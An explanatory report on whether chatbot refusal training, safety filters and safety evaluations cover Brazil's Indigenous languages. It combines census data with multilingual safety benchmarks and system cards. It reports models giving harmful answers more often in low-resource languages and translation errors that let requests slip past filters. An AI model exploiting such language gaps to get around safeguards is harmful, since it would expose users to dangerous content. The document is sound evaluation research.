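# AI safety tests, refusal training and Brazil's Indigenous languages: how far coverage reaches, and what language shift predicts

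## Brazil's Indigenous languages and how chatbots learn to refuse

Brazil's Indigenous languages are those of the peoples who lived there before Portuguese colonisation began in 1500, and of their descendants. Nearly all Brazilians speak Portuguese, but close to half a million Indigenous people use an Indigenous language at home, alongside Portuguese or instead of it. Most of these languages have few speakers and little written text, which makes them hard for companies that build chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to work with. These companies train their chatbots to decline harmful requests, and both they and outside researchers test whether the training has worked. The training material and the test questions are text written in particular languages.

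### The languages and their speakers

The most recent count comes from the 2022 census by IBGE, the national statistics institute. In *2022 Census*, the institute's announcement of the results, Peters and Loschi (2025) report 295 Indigenous languages and 474,856 speakers aged two and over. Tikúna has the most speakers (51,978), followed by Guarani Kaiowá (38,658), Guajajara (29,212) and Kaingang (27,482). Some languages were reported by only one person each.

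The average of about 1,600 speakers per language is misleading because a few large languages pull it up. The ten largest are listed below, with numbers from IBGE's *Etnias e Línguas Indígenas*, the slides that present the census results. An Indigenous Land is a territory that the Brazilian state has delimited for an Indigenous people.

| Language | Speakers aged two and over | Share living in Indigenous Lands |
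|---|---|---|
| Tikúna | 51,978 | 88% |
| Guarani Kaiowá | 38,658 | 82% |
| Guajajara | 29,212 | 90% |
| Kaingang | 27,482 | 79% |
| Xavante | 21,772 | 85% |
| Yanomami | 19,174 | 96% |
| Sateré-Mawé | 15,421 | 82% |
| Nheengatu | 13,070 | 40% |
| Munduruku | 12,961 | 80% |
| Tukano | 12,435 | 60% |

These ten account for about half of all speakers. The other 285 languages average roughly 800 speakers each, but most have fewer. In *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2024) used 2010 census figures to sort 221 Brazilian languages by size. They found 5 languages with more than 10,000 speakers, about 35 with between 1,000 and 10,000, 69 with between 100 and 1,000, and 112 with 100 or fewer. The median language has about 100 speakers. They warn that counts for the smallest languages are notoriously imprecise,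 but no plausible correction would bring the median near 1,600. A developer who made a chatbot safe in the ten largest languages would reach about half of the speakers but only about 3 per cent of the languages.

IBGE counted people as speakers only if they identified as Indigenous and used the language to communicate at home. Someone who grew up speaking Terena but now lives in a Portuguese-speaking household is therefore not counted. The size of a people also does not predict how many speak its language. The Kokama (64,327 people) and the Makuxí (53,446) are the second and third largest Indigenous peoples in Brazil, yet neither people's language is among the ten most spoken Indigenous languages.

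Many speakers also know Portuguese and can use a chatbot in it, but others may not be able to. IBGE's census summary, *O Brasil Indígena*, reports that 181,641 Indigenous people aged five and over spoke no Portuguese at home, of whom 165,182 lived in Indigenous Lands. Some may well use Portuguese elsewhere, such as at school or work, so the number is an upper estimate of those who could not use it at all.

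The total of 295 is uncertain because it depends on where one draws the line between one language and the next. Agência Brasil's *Brazil speaks Portuguese plus over 150 indigenous languages* (2014) lists three lower counts: 150 to 160 from the linguist Wilmar da Rocha D'Angelis, 170 from the database Ethnologue, and 199 from a laboratory at the University of Brasília. IBGE started from the names people gave. According to its full census report, *Etnias e línguas indígenas* (2025), census workers chose each name from a list of known spellings or typed it in as they heard it. Staff then matched the typed entries to the list, first by exact spelling, then with software that compares strings of letters, and finally by hand. They gave new codes to names that seemed to stand for a language not yet on the list, and excluded answers too vague to identify. This procedure can count two names separately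 even when a linguist would assign them to one language. The total also includes languages of recent migrants, such as the Warao from Venezuela.

### Families and the several kinds of Guarani

Linguists group languages into families, whose members descend from a common ancestor. Languages in the same family can still differ greatly, and Agência Brasil gives the example of Portuguese and Hindi, which are both Indo-European. Brazil has two very large groupings, Tupi and Macro-Jê, each containing several smaller families. Tupi includes the Guarani varieties, Guajajara, Sateré-Mawé, Munduruku and Nheengatu, while Macro-Jê includes Kaingang and Xavante. Other families include Arawak (Aruak in Portuguese), with Terena and Baniwa, Carib, with Makuxí, and smaller ones such as those of Tukano and Yanomami. A few languages are isolates, with no known living relatives, and Tikúna is usually classed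 as one of them. IBGE describes its own classification as one of several possible ones, and specialists disagree in particular about exactly which languages belong to Macro-Jê.

A language model can sometimes apply what it has learned from a larger language to a smaller, related one, but Tikúna, the most spoken Indigenous language in Brazil, has no larger relative.

Guarani, by contrast, has a very large relative, but the two differ despite the shared name. IBGE counts 50,034 Guarani Kaiowá, 9,373 Guarani Mbya, 7,146 Guarani Nhandeva and 3,683 Avá-Guarani in Brazil, plus 17,795 people who answered only "Guarani". These figures cover members of each people, whether or not they speak the language. Millions of people speak the Guarani of Paraguay and Bolivia. Pinhanez and colleagues, who worked with a Guarani Mbya school on the edge of São Paulo, judge Mbya to be as different from that Guarani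 as Portuguese is from Spanish. A Portuguese reader can follow much of a Spanish text but would notice at once that it was in the wrong language.

Paraguayan Guarani is an official language of Paraguay, and most Guarani text online is in this variety. For Mbya, which has about 6,000 speakers in Brazil, Pinhanez and colleagues found few translated texts and little digitised material. A dataset labelled "Guarani" therefore most likely contains the Paraguayan variety, and a model's good performance on it is only weak evidence of how well the model handles Kaiowá or Mbya.

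Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text to train or test a model on, however many people speak it. The amount of text often doesn't match the number of speakers. Southern Quechua, in the Andes, has around five million speakers, about as many as Bulgarian, but far less text online. In Brazil, a shortage of text mostly coincides with a shortage of speakers. Pinhanez and colleagues report that about half of the Brazilian languages with ten speakers or fewer have no Wikipedia page about them in English or Portuguese, and neither do about a fifth of those with between 10 and 1,000 speakers. Wikipedia pages written in these languages are even rarer.

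Much communication in these languages is also oral, and a text-based chatbot reaches only people who can read. Peters and Loschi report that 78.55 per cent of speakers aged 15 and over can read and write. The census counts people as literate if they can read and write a simple note in a language they know, so an unknown share of that group may write only in Portuguese.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

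A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues the text it is given. Developers build the model in stages, and at each stage they choose which languages to include.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and styles of writing. The less text a language has in the collection, the less it shapes the parameters, so a language with only a dictionary and a few schoolbooks hardly affects them. In 2024, Pinhanez and colleagues thought it unlikely that standard models had ever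 been trained on samples of the endangered languages they work on, though this may no longer hold for the larger languages.

A model that has only been pretrained does not reliably refuse requests. If it is given the opening of a harmful text, it will tend to continue it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, usually in two steps. In the first step, developers collect example requests with answers written by people or other models, and train the model on these pairs much as they did in pretraining. The chosen answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it is harmless.

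In the second step, the model produces several answers to the same request, and human raters, or an AI model that follows written principles, mark which answer is better. In a common version, a separate model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that would score well. Harmless requests matter as much as harmful ones, since a model trained on too many refusals may decline to explain how to kill the wasps in a roof because the question contains the word "kill".

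A rater who cannot read Xavante cannot judge an answer in it, and the same goes for an AI rater that knows little of the language. Still, refusal behavior learned in English carries over to other languages to some extent.

Many companies add a filter, a separate model that screens requests or answers for harmful content. A filter typically scores each text, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. This can catch a request that the chatbot would have answered. But developers also train filters on text, so a filter may fail in the same languages as the chatbot.

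Developers and researchers test how well refusal training works by running safety evaluations, which give a model a fixed set of requests and score whether its answers are harmful. If a model gives harmful answers to 25 of 500 harmful requests, its harmful-answer rate is 5 per cent. Because the set stays the same, testers can compare models or languages. To run the same evaluation in Kaingang, someone has to translate the 500 requests, and a person or program has to score the answers. English dominates existing tests, and their coverage of other languages is uneven.

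The scorer has to tell apart refusal, compliance and misunderstanding, as an invented and harmless example shows. A student writes to a chatbot in Kaingang and asks for a note, signed in the teacher's name, that excuses the student from tomorrow's exam. The developer has decided that the chatbot should not write such notes. If the chatbot refuses, it declines to sign for the teacher and perhaps offers to help the student write to the teacher instead. If it complies, it writes the note. If it misunderstands, it may recognise the word for "teacher" and explain how to become one, or produce a string of words that no Kaingang speaker could understand.

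Only the refusal is evidence that the training works in Kaingang. But a scorer who checks only for harmful content would also mark the paragraph on becoming a teacher as safe, because it contains no forged note. That safety would disappear once the model learned enough Kaingang to follow the request, unless it had also learned to refuse by then. Real evaluations use requests about subjects such as weapons, fraud or self-harm, and the same three outcomes are possible.

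In which of Brazil's Indigenous languages do refusal training and filters work, in which has anyone tested whether they do, and what coverage can we expect in the future? Portuguese has been displacing these languages for five centuries, and between 2010 and 2022 the share of Indigenous people who speak one fell again, although the number of speakers grew. How well this history predicts AI safety coverage depends on how closely the causes of language loss resemble developers' reasons for leaving a language out. If they are similar enough, chatbots could end up with protections in Portuguese, perhaps in a few of the largest Indigenous languages, and in none of the rest.

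## What it means for a safety measure to cover a language

Coverage is the extent to which a safety measure works in a given language and someone has shown that it works. A developer who says that a chatbot's protections cover Kaingang could mean any of five things:

1. The chatbot understands requests in Kaingang and can write answers in it.
2. It refuses harmful requests in Kaingang and still answers harmless ones.
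3. The filter model recognises harmful text in Kaingang.
4. A safety evaluation exists in Kaingang.
5. Someone can score the answers in Kaingang reliably.

Whether the protection works depends on understanding, refusals and filtering, and people need the test and the scoring to know that it works. A language is fully covered only if all five conditions hold, and each can hold partly.

English is not always the safest language, so "as safe as in English" would be a poor standard for refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten languages. In its tests, the versions of the chatbot Grok that do not reason before answering gave unsafe answers to 35.4 per cent of requests in English and 18.8 per cent in Bengali.

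### When one condition holds without another

A model can write a language well and still comply with harmful requests in it. Sailor2, an open model for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 39 per cent of the Javanese prompts in *IndoSafety*, a safety evaluation in Indonesian and three local languages (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025). Most of its answers were in Javanese, so it clearly had some command of the language. A model can also read a language without replying in it. GPT-4o replied in Indonesian to many of the prompts in Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra.

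Refusals can also work in a language that nobody has tested. Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2 further on about 2,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers, all in formal Indonesian. Its unsafe answers to 500 Javanese prompts then fell from 196 to 45. The training would have made Sailor2 just as safe in Javanese without a Javanese test, but nobody could have shown the improvement.

Filters can fail on text that other models handle. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight filter models on conversations between a user and a chatbot, some of which broke a written policy. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct (twice the product of the two, divided by their sum). A filter must do well on both to score near 100.

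Seven of the eight filters did worse in the African languages than in English. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 95 when the conversations and policies were in English and 52 when both were in African languages. DeepSeek-3.1, a general chat model, scored 81 on the same task in the African languages. Only PolyGuard improved, from 58 to 61. A filter that works as well in another language as in English can partly make up for a chatbot that fails to refuse harmful requests in that language, though a filter that scores 61 still makes many errors.

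A language can have a safety test but no reliable way to score the answers. Researchers often use a language model, instead of a human, to judge another model's answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used such judges. Eight reported no comparison with human scores or reference answers, and three of those eight used the judges on low-resource languages. One relied on GPT-4o alone to score Nepali, citing earlier work on how many languages the model handles. None of the 33 papers included an Indigenous language of the Americas.

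Skipping the human check is risky because LLM judges are least reliable in the languages whose speakers are hardest to find. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as judges in 25 languages. The consistency of their verdicts across languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it.

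Some judges do much better on safety. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 agreed with human reviewers on at least 93 per cent of a sample of answers. But native speakers reviewed only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and reviewers relied on Google Translate for the other languages.

A language can also have speakers who could score a safety test but no test for them to score. A bilingual Kaingang teacher, for example, could tell at once whether a chatbot had refused to forge a note, but has nothing to score until someone writes the prompts.

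### Listed as supported, or shown to work

Qwen3Guard, a filter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, supports 119 languages and dialects, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The report gives test results for users' requests in 40 languages and for chatbots' answers in 17, so more than half of the 119 have no score. For 30 of the 40, the main results give only an average, which was 84 for the largest version in its stricter setting, compared with 92 in English. That is a good average, but it could easily include a language that scored 50.

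The training data were even more concentrated, with 13 languages making up about 95 per cent of the examples. Qwen Team attribute the good scores in languages with few examples to the underlying Qwen3 model, which was trained on text in many languages. This may be right for the languages they tested, but when Abdullahi and colleagues tried Qwen3Guard on their own material, its score fell from 64 in English to 42 with conversations and policies in African languages.

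*CREST* (2025) describes a filter model for 100 languages whose developers rely more openly on the same hope. They sorted the languages into clusters, picked one or two well-resourced languages from each, and trained the filter on those 13. The other 87 depend on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language appears in another that the training did not include. This saves a great deal of money, and it may work well for a language that closely resembles one of the 13. There would be less reason to expect it to work for Tikúna, which has no known relatives.

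"Supported" often means that a developer expects a safety measure to work in a language. Showing that it works in Kaingang requires a published score for Kaingang itself, based on prompts that Kaingang speakers have read, and some evidence that the scoring agrees with the speakers' own.

### Varieties, translation and incomprehension

Passing a safety evaluation in Paraguayan Guarani may not show that a chatbot is safe in Guarani Mbya or Guarani Kaiowá. Pinhanez and colleagues judged Mbya to be as far from Paraguayan Guarani as Portuguese is from Spanish, and few people would accept a Spanish test as proof that a chatbot was safe in Portuguese. How close Kaiowá is to Paraguayan Guarani is a separate question, but the census counts Kaiowá as a language of its own.

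Even a change of register can alter the result. SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers to 13.6 per cent of the *IndoSafety* prompts in formal Indonesian and to 19.8 per cent of the same prompts in colloquial Indonesian. Sailor2's rate fell from 40.2 per cent in formal Indonesian to 32.8 per cent in colloquial. Testers therefore cannot assume that two varieties of Guarani will give the same score.

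A good result in Paraguayan Guarani is some reason for optimism about Kaiowá, and the Guarani prompts would make a useful first draft of a Kaiowá test. Kaiowá speakers would still have to correct the prompts, and testers would then have to run them again.

A developer could also have a system translate each message into Portuguese and check the Portuguese, but this protection depends on an accurate translation. In MultiJail, a safety test in ten languages, Zhang and colleagues found that translators had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car" and "roofie a drink" into "steal a drink". A Portuguese filter would find nothing harmful in "warm a car", so it would let the request through.

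The damage depends on what the chatbot receives. If it also gets only the translation, it will explain how to warm a car, which is useless but harmless. If it gets the original while the filter reads the translation, the request for help with car theft gets through. A test of such a system has to run text in the original language through every step, because testing the Portuguese filter alone would miss the translation error.

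A model that cannot read a language is harmless only until it learns the language, unless it also learns to refuse harmful requests. In the meantime, it fails people who need a careful answer. Someone who writes in Kaingang about wanting to die is no safer if the model replies about something else. Azmi and colleagues left two Indonesian models, Cendol and Komodo, out of their results because the models handled the prompts too poorly to evaluate, which is better than recording them as safe.

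### What a locally written test adds

A translated test is evidence about the harms it includes, provided the translation is sound. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts, and the raters found notable problems or worse in 106. Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much harder a prompt was to handle safely in a given language than in English. Bad translations seem to distort results on individual prompts more than overall scores.

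The speakers also found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with unusually large differences from English, such as references to the FBI or to US social security numbers. The sample is small, and it doesn't cover harms that the original English test left out.

*IndoSafety* was an attempt to include those harms. Azmi and colleagues began with just under 1,500 general prompts, most of which they translated from English and adapted, for example by changing a social security number to an Indonesian identity number and "DeShawn" to "Slamet". They then wrote 321 prompts by hand about harms specific to Indonesia, including insults to local religions, ethnic stereotypes, disputed history and supernatural claims presented as fact. They used an open model, QwQ-32B, to generate more prompts in the same style, which people then checked. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were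 unsuitable because their safety filters blocked the sensitive material.

The result was 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian. Azmi and colleagues took 500 of them and made versions in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Machine translation or GPT-4o produced the first drafts, and native speakers corrected them. They tested ten models, six of them in at least one local language. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from those six, and a dash means the model does not support that language.

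| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| SEA-LION-v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |

These models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates. Every model except Sailor2 was less safe in the local languages than in formal Indonesian. Building a model for the region did not guarantee safety there, since SahabatAI's rate in Sundanese was three times GPT-4o's.

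The local prompts, which make up 123 of the 500 in each language, also drew unsafe answers more often than the general ones. In formal Indonesian, Qwen2.5-7B, a general multilingual model, gave unsafe answers to 30 per cent of the local prompts and about 10 per cent of the rest. Without the local prompts, its overall rate would have been about 10 per cent instead of 15. For Claude 3 Haiku the difference was smaller, roughly 11 per cent against 6.

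The scoring is weaker than the prompts. GPT-4o judged every answer, including its own, by replying in Indonesian to yes-or-no questions such as whether the answer could offend followers of a religion. A single "yes" classified the answer as unsafe. Azmi and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 100 formal and 100 colloquial prompts and found high agreement. Native speakers corrected the test in Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, but no speaker checked the scores in those languages. The prompts are also all direct requests that call for caution, so a model that refused everything would score very well.

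A locally written test also depends on whose view of harm its writers adopt. *IndoSafety* treats support for regional separatism as harmful, and some Papuans would disagree. A Brazilian test might include requests for help with illegal gold mining in an Indigenous Land, or requests to write false rumours about a vaccination team. The people who live there may rank those harms differently from a developer or a ministry.

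Local content does not guarantee that small languages stay in a test, either. Abdullahi and colleagues started with questions from health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. They used GPT-5 and other models to turn these into policies and conversations in English, then translated them into 11 languages with Google Translate. They dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because an automated check of translation quality gave it scores of almost zero out of 100. No Tumbuka speaker reviewed the text, so the low scores may reflect flaws in the check as well as in the translation. Nyanja, also from Malawi, stayed in, but its 39 test items, against 435 for Swahili, are too few to give more than a rough error rate.

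### Counting languages or counting speakers

A safety measure's coverage of Brazil's linguistic diversity can be counted as a share of languages or of speakers, so any statement about coverage needs to specify which. A good test in Guarani Kaiowá and no other Indigenous language would cover 1 of 295 languages, or 0.3 per cent, but about 8 per cent of speakers by the census figures that Peters and Loschi report. Adding Tikúna, Guajajara and Kaingang, which together with Guarani Kaiowá are the four largest languages, would raise coverage to 1.4 per cent of languages and about 31 per cent of speakers.

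The shares of speakers are approximate because the census let each person report up to three languages. Someone who speaks both Kaiowá and Kaingang appears in both counts, so adding the counts can overstate the number of people reached. The error is probably small for these four languages because most of their speakers live outside the upper Rio Negro, northern Pará and the Xingu park, which the census found to be the most multilingual areas.

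The right denominator depends on the aim. A company that wants to prevent as many harmful answers as possible has reason to count speakers, or better still, the speakers who use its chatbot. Someone who thinks each people has an equal claim to protection in its own language will count languages, so a language with 100 speakers matters as much as Tikúna.

Neither count separates speakers who can also use Portuguese from those who can't. A developer concerned with the people who have the fewest alternatives would start with those who speak no Portuguese at home, and would need to know which languages they speak. The developer might then prioritize a smaller language with many monolingual speakers over a larger one whose speakers mostly use Portuguese as well.

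## Which languages published safety tests and refusal training include

A search for published safety evaluations found none in any Indigenous language of Brazil. The closest was a 2023 test of GPT-4 that included Guarani, most likely the Paraguayan variety. Several prominent tests also omit Portuguese, so for some chatbots, public evidence does not show that the protections work even in Brazil's main language.

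Developers usually release a large model with a system card, a document that describes its training and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 names seven test languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names none in its sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gives a single result for multilingual safety without listing the languages tested. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes ran tests in ten languages. The table lists these alongside three academic tests.

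| Test | Languages | Requests per language | Portuguese | Indigenous language of Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | Not given | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | None named | Not given | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Several, not named | Not given | Not stated | Not stated |
| Vij and colleagues | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Up to 699 (148 in Cantonese) | No | No |
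| MultiJail | Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai, Vietnamese | 315 | No | No |
| IndoSafety | Indonesian (formal and colloquial), Javanese, Minangkabau, Sundanese | 2,514 in formal Indonesian, 500 in each of the others | No | No |
| UbuntuGuard | English and ten African languages | Varies (435 in Swahili, 39 in Nyanja) | No | No |

Some recent tests cover more languages. IndicSafe covers 12, all from South Asia, and Minionese covers 18. But a team limited to 10 or 20 languages tends to pick those with the most speakers or those its own members can read, and either rule excludes a language with 50,000 speakers.

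### What the companies report

Anthropic used its seven languages in tests that give the model a single request. The requests cover 16 areas of the company's usage policy, from illegal drugs to violent extremism. Without added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67 per cent of the harmful requests. In the Claude app, where Anthropic adds instructions, the rate was 99.53 per cent. The model refused none of the harmless requests in the first setting and 0.34 per cent in the second. Anthropic used the same seven languages for the four earlier Claude models in its comparison. It names no language for its tests of longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful.

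Each of these rates combines all seven languages. If every language had an equal share of the requests, one of them could have scored as low as 63 per cent while the other six scored 100. Nothing suggests that Claude has such a gap, but other models have had one. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, took earlier results in ten languages and identified each model's lowest score. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT beat Google's PaLM-2 on average, by 86 to 82, but its lowest score was 63 and PaLM-2's was 70, so a buyer who cared about the worst-served users would have picked PaLM-2. Yong and colleagues recommend that developers publish the lowest score as well as the average.

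Anthropic does measure how capable Claude is in other languages. The same card includes results on GMMLU, a general knowledge test available in 42 languages, including Portuguese. A developer can therefore measure how well a model answers exam questions in Portuguese without publishing anything about how it handles harmful requests in that language.

OpenAI instead builds its main safety test from conversations that represent difficult cases from real use, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Many Brazilians use ChatGPT, so some of these conversations may well be in Portuguese. Few or none will be in Kaingang or Xavante, because so few people write to chatbots in those languages, and poor answers may discourage them further. OpenAI gives no breakdown by language, so outsiders can't check. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI had other models generate the attacks, but it doesn't say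 in which languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, has chapters on jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and hallucinations, and none of those headings refers to languages.

The table describes the system cards of September 2026, and both companies now have newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. A company could add a language in any release.

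### The government institutes' joint exercise

The joint exercise is the most informative public test for anyone who wants to add a language, because the institutes describe what went wrong in each language. Singapore's AI safety institute led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run them. Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B in the results, without saying which is which.

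The full set has 699 requests: 251 jailbreaks, 148 about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The institutes translated the requests from English with a mix of human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. A third model scored the answers, then people at the institutes scored them too. Where the scores differed, the human score counted. An answer was acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant to the request, which is stricter than requiring only that it contain no harmful content.

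On average, 85.1 per cent of Model A's answers and 73.7 per cent of Model B's were acceptable. Model A stayed above 80 per cent in every language and Model B above 60. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but none fell more than about 10 to 15 per cent behind it. Jailbreaks were the weakest category and intellectual property was generally the strongest. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 per cent for Model A and 14 per cent for Model B.

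The results vary more between languages than the averages show. The table shows how often the judge and the human scorers disagreed and the main problems the institutes noted.

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed | What the institutes noted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5% or less | Most disagreements concerned privacy |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Answers drifted into a similar language; unacceptable answers about as frequent as in English |
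| Malay | 5% or less | Answers drifted into a similar language; some warnings followed by harmful detail |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | About half of jailbreak answers acceptable for at least one model; the two models up to 31 points apart in a category |
| Korean | 6.7% | About half of jailbreak answers acceptable for at least one model; indirect refusals |
| French | 8.3% | Indirect refusals; no mixing of languages |
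| Farsi | 8.9% | Refusals offered less useful alternatives than in English; more invented or meaningless text |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Some warnings followed by harmful detail |
| Telugu | 15.0% | More invented or meaningless text; some warnings followed by harmful detail |
| Japanese | 18.9% | About half of jailbreak answers acceptable for at least one model; indirect refusals |

The judge's errors do not follow the amount of text in a language. The judge disagreed with human annotators most in Japanese, which has an enormous amount of text, but did about as well in Kiswahili, which has far less, as in English. This seems to conflict with Fu and Liu's finding that judges are particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages, but the two studies measured different things. Fu and Liu compared a judge's verdicts across languages, while the institutes compared a judge's verdicts with people's.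 The institutes also used one judge and a few annotators per language, so a single strict or lenient annotator could move a figure by several points. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that a judge works in a language because that language has a lot of text.

The 19 per cent disagreement is also larger than the gap between English and the other languages. If the institutes had relied on the judge alone, they could not have said with any confidence whether responses in Japanese were less safe than those in English.

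Most disagreements arose when the model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of hair from a named man asked whether it would do for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human scorer did not, because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. A judge could make this error in any language, but in Kaingang there might be nobody on the testing team who could notice it.

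Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that machine translation kept confusing it with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of the output. The institute translated only 148 of the requests, covering privacy and intellectual property, so Cantonese has no results for jailbreaks or crime. Someone who used a translation system to draft a test in Guarani Mbya could expect it to confuse Mbya with Paraguayan Guarani, and would need a Mbya speaker to catch the errors.

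Location mattered as well as language. The institute translated the requests for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so copying it there was not a violation. Guarani Mbya has speakers in Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay, so a test about land or medicines could also be affected by differences between national laws.

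The scores are of limited use now because both models date from 2024 and the institutes ran each language only once, apart from some repeat runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin to check consistency. The institutes picked languages for which they had native speakers and linguistic expertise. Kiswahili is probably on the list because Kenya took part; no Brazilian institute did. If Brazil joined a later round, Portuguese would be an obvious addition, but an Indigenous language would still need someone to argue for it and speakers with time to translate and score.

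### Portuguese

More than 200 million people speak Portuguese in Brazil, but it is not among Anthropic's seven languages, the institutes' ten, MultiJail's ten or the ten in the older results that Yong and colleagues reanalysed. This omission is less worrying than it would be for Kaingang, because Portuguese has a great deal of text and is closely related to Spanish, French and Italian. A model that refuses reliably in those languages will probably do so in Portuguese. But this is an inference from related languages, and a developer with millions of Brazilian users could easily test Portuguese directly.

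Safety tests can also mislead when their scoring is less accurate in one language than in another. Researchers at the University of São Paulo found that an automated judge missed four times as many failures in Portuguese as in English. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers in each language, and the judge misses 5 in English and 20 in Portuguese. The tester will report 95 failures in English and 80 in Portuguese, so the chatbot will look safer in Portuguese even though it is equally unsafe in both.

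A reader who saw only the two totals would have no reason to doubt the judge's scores. Checking them against human scores is easy in Portuguese because many people can read the answers. For a language with 100 speakers, scoring even a sample might take a noticeable share of the time of everyone who can read the language.

### The languages of filter models

Filter models include Portuguese more often. Meta lists eight languages for Llama Guard 3, an open filter from 2024: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, including Portuguese. Qwen3Guard lists 119, including Portuguese along with Haitian Creole and Papiamento, both Caribbean creoles. None of the three lists includes an Indigenous language of the Americas, not even Paraguayan Guarani, which has millions of speakers.

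Qwen3Guard lists 119 languages because the underlying Qwen3 model supports them. Developers usually build a filter by taking a model that already reads many languages and training it to recognise harmful content, then list the languages the model reads. They would therefore most likely add a language such as Tikúna after the developers of a general model had collected enough Tikúna text to claim support for it. Until then, a Brazilian service screening messages in Tikúna has no open filter whose developers say it works in that language, and none with a published score for it.

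### Research papers

University groups can study languages with no commercial value, so academic research might fill the gaps that companies leave. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". The papers came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for work on language and computing. They expected these papers to be more linguistically diverse than those from general machine learning conferences. They read each paper, discarded the 28 per cent unrelated to the safety of language models, and recorded which languages the rest had studied.

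Their yearly counts add up to 169 papers on English alone and 49 that included any other language. English-only papers led in every area of safety they examined, and the imbalance was greatest for jailbreaks and for alignment, which includes methods for training models to behave as intended. Mandarin came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English.

They describe the gap as growing, which is true of the number of papers. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. However, the share of papers that included other languages rose slightly, from 19 per cent in 2020–2022 to 23 per cent in 2023–2024. The early years had so few papers that this rise could be chance, but research on other languages has grown about as fast as the field, from a very low base.

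This growth does little for small languages. Papers on languages other than English usually cover many at once, so a language can appear in the record without anyone having studied it closely. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Yong and colleagues' chart of the languages labels about 40, including Portuguese, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, but none Indigenous to the Americas.

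The survey may have missed some work. It stops at the end of 2024, and it would not count a paper on insults in Brazilian social media unless the abstract used one of the two words. But it did include workshops, where research on a single language other than English appears relatively often and where a paper about Guarani or Quechua would most likely have been.

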